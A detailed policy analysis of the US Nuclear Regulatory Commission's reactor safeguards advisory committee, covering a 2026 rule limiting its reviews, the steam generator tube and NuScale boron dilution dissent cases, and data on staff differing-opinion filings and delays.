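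The case for ending automatic review is strongest for renewals. The NRC has approved dozens under established guidance, and the Commission can still ask for the committee's advice on an unusual plant. The limit on reviews that members start themselves is more worrying, because members may be the first to notice a problem that doesn't come up in any application. Gayed also lists the 90-day deadline for answering the committee's proposals for new rules among the NRC's cutbacks. Those proposals were the only case in which a regulation required a reasoned answer.

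The rule also excludes offsite emergency planning, physical security and routine radiation protection from the committee's scope. Other agencies and NRC offices deal with these subjects, and Halnon had already told the commissioners that members did not need to study evacuation plans. But the committee's 1966 warning about emergency planning is one of the best-known examples of its influence. Under the new rule, the committee would be much less able to give a similar warning.

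In the announcement, which Newsroom America republished as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Nieh said the reform focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Halnon endorsed the rule as reflecting the committee's mission. His support is some evidence that the members can work within the new limits. But he was not a neutral judge of those limits, since in June he had described the committee as constrained by the executive order and the Commission's expectations.

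The NRC issued this as a direct final rule, without first publishing a proposal for comment. The public can comment until 17 December 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments, in which case it must withdraw the rule.

Only Congress can remove the compulsory reviews in the Atomic Energy Act. Several recent proposals would remove them and let the Commission decide what the committee reviews. One, from Idaho National Laboratory, would also remove the requirement to publish the committee's reports on applications. Supporters of these changes expect many applications for designs that the NRC has already approved, and the committee would have little to add to most of them.

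Bowen and colleagues agree that the committee should be able to skip such reviews, but they want its members to decide. They argue that commissioners have less technical expertise and would rely on advice from the staff, who may prefer the committee not to examine their work. The commissioners also have to worry that the president could fire them. If Congress repealed the requirement while the executive order remained in force, the committee's legal minimum would no longer include reviewing new applications unless the Commission asked it to.

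### A letter after six months of closed sessions

The committee's letter on the licensing overhaul is a good example of what the public can still see. The members discussed the proposed rule with NRC staff on 8 and 9 July 2026, a week before it appeared in the Federal Register, and sent their letter on 24 July. In ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), they wrote that they had also "benefitted from a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements" over the previous six months.

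They supported the overhaul "at a high level" and welcomed less prescriptive rules, but warned that the staff had changed so much so quickly that parts might contradict each other. They advised the staff to look for gaps and contradictions during the public comment period. They also raised more specific problems:

- **Choosing a site.** The NRC would set requirements partly by estimating the radiation dose at the site boundary if protective equipment failed. The draft guidance covers a loss of cooling, but does not make clear whether applicants must also consider a power surge with no emergency shutdown. In some very small reactors, that could be much worse.
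- **Layers of protection.** According to the draft guidance, a design that complies with the main licensing rules automatically has enough independent layers of protection. The committee agreed that this was true of large water-cooled reactors, but not that it was necessarily true of new types.
- **Changes to existing plants.** Companies could make more changes without NRC approval if their calculations showed a small enough increase in risk. They would also have to show that they had kept adequate safety margins, but the guidance has little on how to judge this. The committee wanted NRC inspectors to check these judgments early on.

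The staff proposed offering a simpler set of quality assurance requirements only for repeat versions of a plant. The committee suggested that the first plant of a new design might be able to use them too.

The draft rule would also let applicants exclude accident-starting events that occur less than once in a million years, after allowing for uncertainty. The committee called the rule's frequency limits a source of "welcome analytical discipline", though it thought the differences from an existing method could cause confusion. It did not return to Martin's warning that many rare accidents can add up to a significant risk, and no member attached added comments. The proposed limit is less vulnerable to his objection because it applies to the events that start accidents rather than to each possible sequence of failures, but it does not remove the problem.

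The public can read the letter, the proposed rule and a transcript of the July meeting. The transcript of the first day, NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), is 111 pages long. They cannot see what members asked for in the closed sessions, what the staff changed as a result, or whether anyone dropped an objection. The committee ended the letter by saying it did not want a response, so the staff do not have to explain publicly which suggestions they accept.

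The committee may have had a good reason to close the sessions. Three months earlier, Bowen and colleagues had warned that White House rules on keeping draft regulations confidential could conflict with the committee's duty to meet in public. If members had waited for the draft to become public, they would have had less chance to influence it. But the committee did not give its reason in the letter.

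The committee is also moving some of its other work out of public meetings. Halnon told the commissioners that members now sometimes settle a question with a one-hour phone call instead of a subcommittee meeting. They also meet the staff privately to compare their lists of novel issues in an application. Bowen and colleagues found that 55 percent of the committee's meetings over four recent fiscal years were fully open, 38 percent were partly closed and 7 percent were fully closed. Such figures would not include calls that replace meetings.

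Halnon saw no point in a formal exchange if the staff had already dealt with members' concerns: "If it's resolved, it's resolved, move on." A call can resolve a misunderstanding faster than a public meeting. But if the committee leaves the matter out of its letter, the commissioners and the public may never learn of the concern or be able to judge whether the answer was good enough.

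## Two disputes that went through both staff dissent and the committee

An NRC employee's objection can also reach the reactor safeguards committee. Under the NRC's 2023 handbook, a panel reviewing a differing professional opinion (DPO) can ask the committee for its view, and the employee who filed the DPO may take part in the meeting. Employees can also discuss an open DPO at committee meetings if they coordinate with their managers, as they can with a pending non-concurrence. The staff must then tell members that the DPO is one employee's opinion and that management has not reached a decision. Until the case closes, the DPO and the panel's report go only to people who need them, so members may hear the argument without reading the panel's analysis.

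The panel reviewing a differing professional opinion (DPO) chooses whether to consult the committee, and the employee cannot insist on it. The official who decides the DPO can reject the committee's advice. But in each of two disputes 20 years apart, the committee examined the same technical question as a dissenting employee. In the first, the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) asked the committee to judge the employee's claims. In the second, the committee and the employee worked on the problem in the same few weeks.

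### Cracks in steam generator tubes

In a pressurised water reactor, the water that cools the core flows at high pressure through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator. It boils separate water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. The tubes make up more than half of the surface that holds in the reactor's own water, and they are an unusually exposed part of it. If a tube breaks, radioactive water can get into the steam system and from there into the open air, bypassing the containment building.

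ACRS's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*, the 2001 report on the first dispute, lists 11 tube ruptures worldwide between 1975 and 2000, with leaks of 112 to 760 gallons a minute.

The NRC originally required plants to repair or retire any tube whose wall had thinned by more than 40 percent. That suited the corrosion of the time, which wore the metal away evenly. Changes in water chemistry largely ended this kind of corrosion, but then tubes began to crack. Inspectors look for cracks by inducing electric currents in the metal and measuring the voltage of the returning signal. They can find most cracks deeper than about 20 percent of the wall. But cracks of the same depth can give very different voltages, so inspectors often can't tell whether a crack has passed 40 percent. Applied strictly, the old rule would have made plants repair or retire every tube with a crack that might be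 too deep.

In Generic Letter 95-05, a 1995 notice to the industry, the staff let companies use the voltage itself as the test. The letter covered only cracks where tubes pass through support plates in certain Westinghouse steam generators. A three-quarter-inch tube could stay in service if its signal was below one volt, and a seven-eighths-inch tube if it was below two. Companies also agreed to use the voltages to estimate how much the tubes might leak in an accident and their condition after another operating cycle. The staff acknowledged that plants might leave some deep cracks in place for that cycle, but thought the public would still have adequate protection.

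Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC staff member, disagreed. One of his main concerns was a break in the main steam pipe. The pressure outside the tubes would then drop suddenly while the pressure inside stayed high, and many cracks could open at once. The leak would carry radioactivity out through the broken pipe and drain water needed to cool the core. Hopenfeld argued that the tubes could leak far more than the staff assumed, and that voltage readings predicted the leakage poorly. He also questioned the staff's analyses of severe accidents and estimates of how much radioactive material would escape.

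#### Six years to an outside review

The argument began while the generic letter was still a proposal. An NRC index entry records that someone forwarded a professional opinion on the voltage criteria before the committee's meeting on 3 August 1994. A committee letter on steam generator rules cites a June 1997 memo about Hopenfeld's DPO, which L. Joseph Callan, then the EDO, sent to the commissioners. Three years later, the agency still had not resolved the DPO.

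The NRC also had a wider problem finding neutral reviewers. Travers (1999), in *Revision of Management Directive 10.159, Differing Professional Views or Opinions*, described complaints that two unnamed employees had made to the commissioners. One wanted the agency to keep better track of follow-up work. The other objected that people who had helped to form a position should not review a challenge to it. William Travers, who had succeeded Callan, added wording on both points but conceded that it could not guarantee independent reviewers. Steam generator tubes are a specialised subject, and many of the agency's best-qualified people had probably worked on the policy in dispute.

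On 15 February 2000 a tube failed at Indian Point 2, a plant north of New York City, and leaked about 150 gallons a minute. The crack had started on the inside of the tube, in the U-shaped bend, and the voltage criteria applied only to cracks at the support plates, so the failure did not prove Hopenfeld right about the criteria. It did show that a crack could still grow until a tube failed in a working reactor, and the committee's panel later cited the accident as proof that such failures still happened. The EDO asked the committee for help on 20 July, five months after the leak. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Indian Point made the old dispute more urgent.

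The committee set up a panel of four of its members and Ron Ballinger, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dana Powers chaired the panel, and three consultants from a university, a national laboratory and the government's standards institute supported it. The panel met for five days in October 2000. It spent the first day on the technical literature, the second with Hopenfeld and NRC engineer Robert Spence, the next two with the staff who defended the criteria, and the last reviewing what it had heard. It finished its report in February 2001, about seven months after the EDO's request.

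#### The panel's verdict

| What Hopenfeld questioned | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Whether the voltage criteria protect the public adequately | The criteria and the monitoring that goes with them can do so |
| Analyses of the accidents that a plant must be designed to survive | Risk analyses should take better account of how damage progresses, especially while pressure is falling |
| Analyses of severe accidents | The staff had no technically defensible analysis of how flawed tubes behave if the reactor's water system stays at high pressure |
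| Electrical inspection of the tubes | Fairly reliable at finding cracks deeper than about 20 percent of the wall, but much less so at measuring their depth |
| Predictions of leaks and ruptures | Plants with seven-eighths-inch tubes need better data, and a new programme should look for cracks that do not grow as the staff's model assumes |
| Estimates of the radioactive release | The staff need a more defensible treatment of iodine |

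The iodine question concerns the burst of radioactive iodine that damaged fuel rods can release into the water when a reactor's power or pressure changes suddenly. The size of the burst affects how much radioactivity escapes through a leaking tube.

The severe accident question was more serious. If the core overheats while the system is still at high pressure, hot gas can travel from the core to the steam generator and heat its tubes. If a cracked tube fails before another part of the system does, much of the radioactive material from the melting core can bypass the containment and escape.

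Hopenfeld lost on his main conclusion, but the panel accepted much of his criticism. The two results are compatible because a cautious rule can be safe enough even if some of the calculations behind it are weak. But weak calculations make it hard to know how much safety margin the rule leaves.

The full committee endorsed the panel's conclusions. Powers passed them on in *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity* and asked the agency to keep the committee informed. One member, William Shack, took no part in the deliberations. The NRC also wrote to another person whose concerns the panel had considered, explaining that the panel saw no need for immediate regulatory action but wanted the staff to better understand how a sudden loss of pressure could damage tubes.

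#### The follow-up

The committee was still checking on this work three years later. It heard from the staff and their contractors in February 2004, finished reviewing their progress in May, and sent the EDO a letter, ACRS (2004). The next EDO, Luis Reyes, replied on 25 August, in a letter that NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* cites. On 17 November, the committee sent another letter, ACRS (2004), further explaining some of its points about tubes in severe accidents. One was about the flow of hot gas towards the steam generator and cooler gas back along the same pipe, which helps determine how hot the tubes get. Reyes replied again in *Resolution of Certain Items Identified by the ACRS In NUREG-1740*, which the NRC released on 26 January 2005.

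By then more than ten years had passed since the committee's 1994 meeting, and almost four since the panel's report. Hopenfeld got a reasoned answer to his overall claim in 2001. But the panel had agreed with him that the staff lacked a sound analysis of severe accidents, so only new research could resolve that part of the dispute. The committee and the staff were still discussing it in late 2004.

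### Water without boron in the NuScale reactor

NuScale's original design puts up to 12 small reactor modules in a shared pool, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity. The modules have no pumps to circulate water through the core. Water heats up in the core, rises through a central chimney called the riser, cools against the steam generator tubes, and sinks back through the downcomer, a ring-shaped space around the riser.

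The water contains boron to help control the chain reaction. In an emergency, valves open between the reactor vessel and the steel containment vessel around it. Steam from the core condenses on cold surfaces and the water runs back to keep the core covered. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed water contains hardly any. This water collects in the downcomer and below the core. The reactor stays shut down as long as the water stays there. If something pushes a large amount into the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

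The following dates come partly from NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*, a list of the committee's letters and the replies to them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May 2018 | NRC staff send NuScale formal questions that lead to its analysis of boron dilution |
| February 2020 | Committee members raise the problem of diluted water in the downcomer |
| 29 April | The committee sends a letter on boron and on the reactor restarting after a shutdown |
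| 1 June | The committee declines to reach a final conclusion on safety |
| 3 June | NuScale presents design changes, and members ask about later actions by operators |
| 2 July | Shanlai Lu, an NRC engineer, signs a non-concurrence |
| 8 July | Lu presents his concerns to the committee |
| 29 July | The committee supports approval, but wants more work on boron |
| 13 August | Lu's division director rejects his objection |
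| 25 August | The EDO answers the committee |
| 28 August | The NRC issues its final safety evaluation |
| September | The NRC approves the standard design |
| 4 November | The committee disagrees with part of the reply on boron |

#### The committee's pressure and the design change

The staff first asked NuScale about boron in May 2018, well before the committee's letters. NuScale (2019) was the company's third set of answers. But the committee seems to have been decisive on the problem of diluted water in the downcomer. After committee meetings drew attention to it, NuScale opened an internal report on its own errors on 27 February 2020 and then changed the design.

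The first proposals did not satisfy Jose March-Leuba, a committee member who specialised in how water and heat behave in accidents. According to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*, he told an April meeting that one fix depended on ten valves all working, which he called "10 single failure points". In its June letter, the committee declined to give a final verdict on the design's safety while the risk of a power surge remained unresolved.

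NuScale then presented a design with holes in the riser, so that water containing boron could flow into the downcomer. It also changed the conditions that trigger the emergency valves. According to the NRC transcript of a later meeting, a member said the changes "certainly address" one part of the problem, the period when the reactor is cooling down without the emergency valves.

The holes work only while they are under water. Once the emergency valves open, the water level drops below them and the downcomer starts to lose its boron. ACRS estimated in its final letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), that in some accidents the water there would become too dilute within a few hours to keep the reactor shut down. Operators would eventually have to refill the reactor, which could push that water into the core. They would also have no way to measure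 where the boron was.

#### Lu's non-concurrence

Lu had contributed to the staff's safety evaluation and had been concerned about boron since at least 2018, when he identified a system that could add boron without pumps. Committee members' questions on 3 June 2020 led him to look at what operators might do after the emergency valves opened. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, considered three ways of adding water with equipment that the NRC does not count as safety equipment.

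The worst method was a cold spray at the top of the reactor vessel. Lu and several colleagues calculated that it could draw water from the downcomer into the core and replace all the water there in less than a minute. Reactor engineers measure the resulting push towards a chain reaction in "dollars". At one dollar, power can rise too fast for ordinary controls to follow. Lu estimated the push at about 21 dollars, enough to overcome all the control rods. A second method, flooding the containment, could add the same amount over 15 minutes.

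These were rough calculations that the staff were still checking. They modeled the spray as starting one hour after the valves opened, which is too early for much dilution, to see how the water would move. Lu then reasoned that the water would move similarly later, when it contained less boron.

Lu put the chance of core damage at between about one in 3 million and one in 30,000 per year. He assumed that the emergency valves would open at least once in 1,000 years, that the core would be in a vulnerable part of its fuel cycle a third of the time, and that operators would make the mistake between once in 1,000 and once in 100 cases. If the valves open once in 1,000 years, multiplying these rates gives at most about one in 300,000. To reach one in 30,000, the valves would have to open once in 100 years. Lu may have had that in mind, because he called once in 1,000 years a minimum and listed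 common events that could open the valves.

Lu also thought the reactor might restart without any operator error. NuScale relied on boron mixing well between the core and the water above it. When Lu assumed slightly less mixing, with 95 percent of the boiled-off water returning from above with its boron, he found that the chain reaction could resume after about 20 hours with every control rod inserted, or nine hours with one stuck. He made a similar objection to the formula for how much boron escapes with the steam, which predicted about half as much as two other sets of data showed.

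He wanted NuScale to change the design again, and believed it could do so without delaying the NRC's review.

#### The staff's answer

In NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, Lu's supervisor, Rebecca Patton, replied to each of his points. Her answers on the physics of an undisturbed reactor were detailed. She wrote that Lu had misunderstood how NuScale used a Finnish experiment. He had objected that the test equipment had very different dimensions from the reactor, but NuScale had used it only to show that boiling mixes boron well, and had calculated the depth of the non-boiling region separately. She also explained that the two data sets Lu preferred for the escape of boron with steam described a theoretical maximum that the reactor would not approach at low temperatures.

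She also disclosed that in the staff's analysis of one small leak, with an unusually cold pool and unfavourable valve behaviour, the water level fell below the riser holes before the emergency valves opened. The staff accepted this case by assuming that every control rod would work, although they normally assume that one sticks.

In her reply on operator actions, Patton said that the water systems in Lu's scenarios would already have shut themselves off, and that operators would need to take several deliberate steps to restart them. She therefore classed the scenarios as multiple operator errors, which belong in the plant's risk assessment and not in the main accident analysis. The NRC's research office had examined them and found that one kind of injection could cause a dangerous surge, but only after an unlikely series of failures. The reactor would have to leak, the control rods and emergency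 valves would both have to fail, and operators would have to depressurise the reactor by other means and then inject water unusually fast.

Patton and Lu were partly answering different questions. The research office's dangerous case began with the control rods failing, while Lu feared that very dilute water could overcome the rods even if they had worked. They disagreed mainly about mixing. The research office expected boiling to keep stirring boron through the core, and cited experiments in which this had happened. Lu expected too much diluted water to arrive too quickly for that.

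Joseph Donoghue, the division director, rejected the objection on 13 August. He was also due to sign the parts of the safety evaluation that Lu opposed, which was normal under the rules then in force. His decision appears in the completed form for the case, NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP*. He called Lu's concerns valid, but found the staff's evaluation thorough and adopted Patton's reply as a large part of his reasoning. Lu continued to non-concur.

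Donoghue also cited the committee's meetings as a reason for confidence, writing that members had "thoroughly considered" the ways a surge could happen. He discussed the committee without mentioning its letter from two weeks earlier, in which members asked for a stronger technical basis for refilling the reactor.

#### Approval with the question still open

In that letter the committee found reasonable assurance that NuScale's reactor would be safe, and it recommended approval. But it wanted to review three unfinished items later, including a strategy for recovering from boron dilution without damaging the core. It also disagreed with the staff's view that the risk assessment did not need updating to include these accidents.

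The members disagreed on a separate question, whether to let the reactor return to low power if a control rod stuck. Most accepted the small risk, but some thought NuScale should have strengthened the design. The letter reports this split without names. This warns the reader, but is much less useful than signed added comments because it leaves out the minority's detailed reasons and how many members held them.

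The committee could support approval because an approved design alone does not allow anyone to operate a reactor. A company that wants to build one needs its own licence and would write the operating procedures at that stage. This resembles the deferral at Kemmerer, except that the NRC would already have approved the design if a later applicant could not write safe procedures for refilling the reactor. The NRC left three unfinished parts of NuScale's design out of its final approval so that it could examine them again, but the protection against boron dilution was not one of them.

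Margaret Doane, the EDO, told the committee on 25 August that she "acknowledges the ACRS request", according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. The staff replied separately on boron. In *ACRS Review of Staff Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, Sunseri (2020), the committee's chairman, wrote that the committee disagreed with that reply on three of its recommendations. The committee did not ask for another reply, but said it would return to the subject when somebody applied for a licence to use the design.

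In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) described three ways that refilling the reactor could restore its natural flow and sweep diluted water into the core. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analysed them. He also partly contradicted Donoghue's account. The staff had based their reply on two research papers, but according to March-Leuba they had not covered the results in detail in the safety evaluation or in their presentations to the committee. He thought the NRC could reasonably wait for the rest of the plant's design, but should not license a plant until it had reviewed these risks.

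The NRC certified NuScale's original design in a rule that took effect on 21 February 2023 (NRC, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*, 2023). NuScale made further changes to the more powerful version to deal with boron, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, two months early (NRC, *NuScale US460*).

Lu could have filed a DPO once the safety evaluation was final. But the DPO filed on NuScale within weeks of the design approval came from John Ma, who had objected to the AP1000 shield building ten years earlier. Ma was worried about earthquakes, not boron, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explained when the NRC released the documents in 2022.

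### What the committee added

Hopenfeld's claims covered metallurgy, inspection methods, accident physics and radioactive releases. An ordinary three-person DPO panel would have struggled to cover all of these without using people who had worked on the voltage criteria. The committee's panel had eight people, including three consultants. It was not completely detached, because NRC staff had hired the consultants and one member, Thomas Kress, had chaired the committee in 1996 when it wrote to the EDO about a proposed steam generator rule. But its findings against the staff are good evidence that it judged the claims for itself.

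In the NuScale case, the committee's expertise was most useful before Lu filed anything. He already knew the boron problem well, but members asked the question about operators that led to his most alarming calculations. Lu took those calculations to the committee while it was still writing its letter. The members had raised the subject of refilling the reactor before he did, and their concerns overlapped with his, so his presentation may have strengthened their view without changing it.

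The 2001 report turned Hopenfeld's criticisms into the committee's own recommendations. The EDO was still answering the committee about them in 2004, and Hopenfeld did not need to file again to keep the subject under discussion. Lu gained less from the committee's involvement. Nobody had asked it to rule on his non-concurrence, so Donoghue could treat the committee's discussions as evidence that the agency had listened, even though the committee shared part of Lu's concern.

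Both employees argued their case at a committee meeting before management made its final decision. The transcript of the panel's day with Hopenfeld is public. Lu's form and technical report are too, but the NRC removed some of NuScale's confidential information, including part of the description of the mixing assumption he was disputing. In August 2020, Sarah Fields of Uranium Watch, a public interest group, complained at a meeting that the committee had not clearly explained its concerns about boron, according to the committee's summary.

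The steam generator panel took seven months, short compared with the years the dispute had already lasted. Plants could keep using the voltage criteria while the panel worked and while the staff did the research it recommended. ACRS's *Minutes of the 675th and 676th Meetings* (2020) record that the committee added a special meeting on 21–24 July to finish its NuScale review. The NRC (2020) announced that it had still issued its safety evaluation on the original 42-month schedule.

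The EDO replied three days before the final safety evaluation, which left little time for a further exchange. The committee discussed the reply at its October meeting, but by the time it wrote to disagree, the NRC had already approved the design.

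## How often staff dissent is filed, how long it takes and what it changes

Managers rejected Shanlai Lu's non-concurrence in six weeks, while Joram Hopenfeld waited more than six years for an outside panel to judge his differing professional opinion (DPO). Few of their colleagues use either procedure. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations (EDO), told Nuclear News in March 2026 that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and that the Differing Views Program is used in about ten of them or fewer. The number of decisions is a rough estimate, and an NRC (2014) blog post put it at "hundreds if not thousands". If there were 1,000 decisions a year, ten objections would be 1% of them.

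### How many objections employees file

The available counts cover different periods and procedures. The oldest count includes Differing Professional Views (DPVs), informal objections that employees at the time had to file with their own office or region before they could take a DPO to the EDO.

| Period | Objections | Average per year | Weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to about 2002 | 39 DPVs and 8 DPOs | About 6 | One dispute could produce both a DPV and a DPO |
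| March 2007 to March 2010 | 20 non-concurrences | About 7 | Auditors thought there might be more |
| 2008 to mid-2025 | 63 DPOs | Between 3 and 4 | Gives no yearly breakdown |
| Around 2026 | Both procedures | 10 or fewer | King's estimate |

NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a set of slides for staff, charts the filings by year. The chart of non-concurrences covers 2007 to 2019, and its vertical axis stops at 25. The axis for differing professional opinions (DPOs) stops at ten, so staff filed few of either, even in the peak years.

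It is hard to say whether these numbers are too low. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed both procedures for the NRC's Office of Enforcement, and the people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A fall might mean that managers are settling more arguments in conversation, or that employees have stopped expecting a fair answer. Nobody counts the disagreements that colleagues settle during ordinary work, and Harrison thought counting them was impossible.

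Long-term trends are even less certain because the early records are poor. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), which drew on a search of five years of files, concluded that the agency had no accurate list of its DPOs. One headquarters office could not account for any DPV files from before 1998.

### What the objections changed

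The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, sent to Congress in July 2025, contains the agency's clearest published figures on outcomes. Of the 63 differing professional opinions filed since 2008, 25 went to appeal, and one appeal changed the outcome.

The report to Congress does not break down the first decisions by outcome. A filer who got everything they wanted would have no reason to appeal, so at most the 38 of 63 who did not appeal can have won outright. The real number is probably lower, because those 38 would also include people who accepted a partial answer or gave up, and contractors, who cannot appeal.

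One reversal in 25 appeals is also very little evidence for estimating a success rate. If every appeal had the same independent chance of succeeding, that result would fit a true chance anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

A more complete study of results is much older. In 2001 the EDO appointed five managers and a union representative to a Special Review Panel. According to NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), the panel read all 47 DPV and DPO files since the previous such review in 1994, and members recused themselves from cases they had been involved in. One of the panel's tasks was to find employees who deserved recognition, so it judged how significant each issue was, how good the submission was and how it affected the agency's work.

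The panel picked out 16 files, then decided that three were not significant enough. Six of the remaining filers had already received adequate recognition. The panel recommended awards for two others, whose objections had both "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for the other five. By this measure, 13 of the 47 files, or 28 percent, contained a significant contribution.

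That figure suggests that counting reversals on appeal misses much of what dissent contributes. The figure is not the share of objections that managers upheld, because an employee can deserve credit for exposing a weak analysis even after losing the main argument, as Hopenfeld did, and may deserve none for winning a trivial point.

Individual cases give a similar impression. The table sorts eight disputes by what happened to the employee's main request. The disputes are a convenience sample, chosen because the public record shows how managers responded and, in most cases, because the safety question was important.

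| Result | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Accepted almost in full | Wording of the gas-cooled reactor assessment |
| Accepted in part, or not accepted but followed by further work | Steam generator tubes, fuel facility licensing, sump blockage, the inspection threshold |
| Rejected | AP1000 shield building, Diablo Canyon, boron in the NuScale reactor |

One in eight is not a reliable estimate of how often dissents succeed, because famous disputes are more likely to have a full public record and probably involve questions on which managers had already taken a firm position. Publication also depends on both the filer and management, and the NRC does not post withdrawn DPOs. The only objection that managers accepted almost in full concerned three paragraphs of text.

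In the middle category, the promised further work may never be done. The auditors described a case from before 2000 in which a panel ruled against the filer but found flaws in an NRC programme and recommended improvements. The office director agreed and sent the recommendations to the responsible division, whose director ignored them. In another case, the agency still had not settled how to carry out the resolution six years after closing the DPO.

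### Why a low success rate proves little

Two agencies can report the same number of objections and successes even if one corrects far more errors. For example, engineers at each agency might notice 50 real errors in a year. At the first, managers correct 49 of them after a conversation. Engineers file a formal objection about the last one, along with 24 objections that turn out to be mistaken, and managers uphold only the correct one. At the second, engineers keep quiet about 25 of the errors and file objections about the other 25, and managers wrongly reject 24 of these. Both agencies would report 25 objections and one success, although the first corrected all 50 errors and the second corrected one.

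The NRC has some features of the first agency. Informal discussion and rapid resolution can settle a dispute early, so somebody has already heard and doubted most of the objections that remain. A fair process would reject many of them.

It also has features of the second. The office whose position is in dispute has usually made the first decision, and the 2000 audit shows that this can affect the outcome. In one case, every member of a DPV panel reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and the panel rejected the objection. The employee then filed a DPO, and a new panel whose members did not report to that director reversed the decision.

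Harrison wrote that the agency had to avoid both discouraging employees from raising sound objections and rejecting sound objections that they did raise. The success rate leaves out objections that were never filed, and it doesn't distinguish objections that were wrongly rejected from those that managers were right to reject.

The NRC did not have the data to tell these cases apart. Harrison could use its tracking systems to confirm complaints about slowness, but they held no data on the other complaints. He recommended that the agency start recording which objections "made a positive difference" and how many hours each one took.

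Some senior managers have argued that the procedures shouldn't be judged by how often filers succeed. William Travers, then the EDO, told the auditors in 2000 that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus". He wanted them to write that objections were "disposed of" rather than "resolved", because a filer might think "resolved" meant that the agency had agreed. Most of the managers who spoke to Harrison in 2018 thought the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because employees should have a formal way to be heard and answered.

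Travers was right that a filer's satisfaction is a poor test, since a good answer can disappoint the filer. But his own test was whether the disclosure was accurate, complete and timely. That mainly measures whether an objection was made known, so managers could pass every time and still reject a correct calculation.

To learn how often that happens, independent experts would have to re-examine a sample of rejected objections on their technical merits. The 2002 Special Review Panel came closest when it considered whether managers had closed each of the 47 cases reasonably, although its members were mostly managers themselves. It also interviewed 19 filers, panel chairs and panel members. Filers disagreed widely about whether the process worked, while panel chairs and members were generally satisfied (NRC, 2002). The Special Review Panel concluded that its interviews had not shown the process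 to be ineffective, only that it could be better.

### How long a decision takes

The evidence on speed is much clearer, and the NRC has missed its own goals for decades.

| Procedure | Goal | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| DPV, 1995 to 2000 | 49 days | Averages from 45 to 198 days across seven offices |
| DPO, 1995 to 2000 | 30 days for the panel and 30 for the decision | About 200 days on average, without the two slowest cases |
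| Non-concurrence, before 2026 | No fixed limit | 59 business days on average |
| DPO, before 2026 | 135 business days, plus up to 92 for an appeal | Often longer in the best-known cases |
| Non-concurrence, from March 2026 | 11 to 15 business days | 7.5 on average in two pilots |
| DPO, from March 2026 | 11 to 21 business days | The pilots covered only non-concurrences |

In the 2000 audit, only one of the seven offices met the DPV goal. At headquarters, panels delivered 11 percent of their reports within the 30 days allowed, and 81 percent of the files gave no reason for the delay. One office director had the panel's recommendations for seven months before telling the filer his decision. Only five of the 27 filers the auditors interviewed said anyone had notified them of a delay.

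The average time for DPOs depends on which cases it includes. The auditors' figure of about 200 days left out one DPO that had been open for six years. Including it raises the average to almost 700 days. Adding another case, in which the panel reported to the EDO in 1991 but the filer did not get a decision until 1994, raises it to more than 900. Increases this large imply that the 200-day average covered only about three cases.

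The 2002 panel thought the short deadlines were part of the problem because they led people to expect a speed the agency rarely achieved. It proposed a single goal of 120 calendar days, with more time allowed for complex cases. Delays continued. Architzel's DPO on sump blockage took 13 months from filing to the decision on his appeal, and Peck's on Diablo Canyon took about 14. The later goals for a decision and an appeal totaled 227 business days, or roughly 11 months.

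These delays are harder to fit within the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300, about 375 business days. An average non-concurrence would take up 16 percent of that time, and a DPO that used all the time allowed for a decision and an appeal would take up 61 percent.

Despite these percentages, a non-concurrence is usually a bigger threat to a licensing schedule than a DPO. A non-concurrence normally holds up a signature, so a delay of 59 business days can push back everything after it, while a DPO suspends nothing. A slow DPO mostly affects safety, because if the filer is right, the agency may rely on the mistake for another year.

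The agency is trying to shorten other procedures for the same reason. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) describes a proposal to simplify and speed up contested hearings, some of which have lasted much longer than the new deadlines allow.

### What filers and managers wanted to fix

Three reviews over 18 years found many of the same problems, although they collected their evidence in different ways.

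| Review | Evidence | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, 2000 | Five years of files, and interviews with 59 people, including 27 filers | Track every case, set more deadlines for DPOs, keep people with authority over the filer off panels |
| Special Review Panel, 2002 | All 47 files since 1994, and interviews with filers, panel members and senior managers | Drop the DPV stage, appoint a programme manager, define a simpler appeal |
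| Harrison, 2018 | More than 400 concerns from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments | Match the effort to the importance of the issue, settle more disputes early, use an ombudsman |

Only nine of the 27 filers told the auditors in 2000 that they thought the agency had directly addressed their issues. Of the 21 who had an opinion on the programme's effectiveness, 11 said it was not effective. Yet 18 of the 27 would use it again, and only three said they never would. Some would use it again because they thought the issue was important, which suggests that they filed partly out of duty and did not necessarily expect to win.

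Several filers blamed the panels. One former employee, who had argued that the agency was relying on incorrect information, said that a panel member assigned to check the calculations had done the original ones. Some people also feared for their careers, which all three reviews treated as a reason employees might not file.

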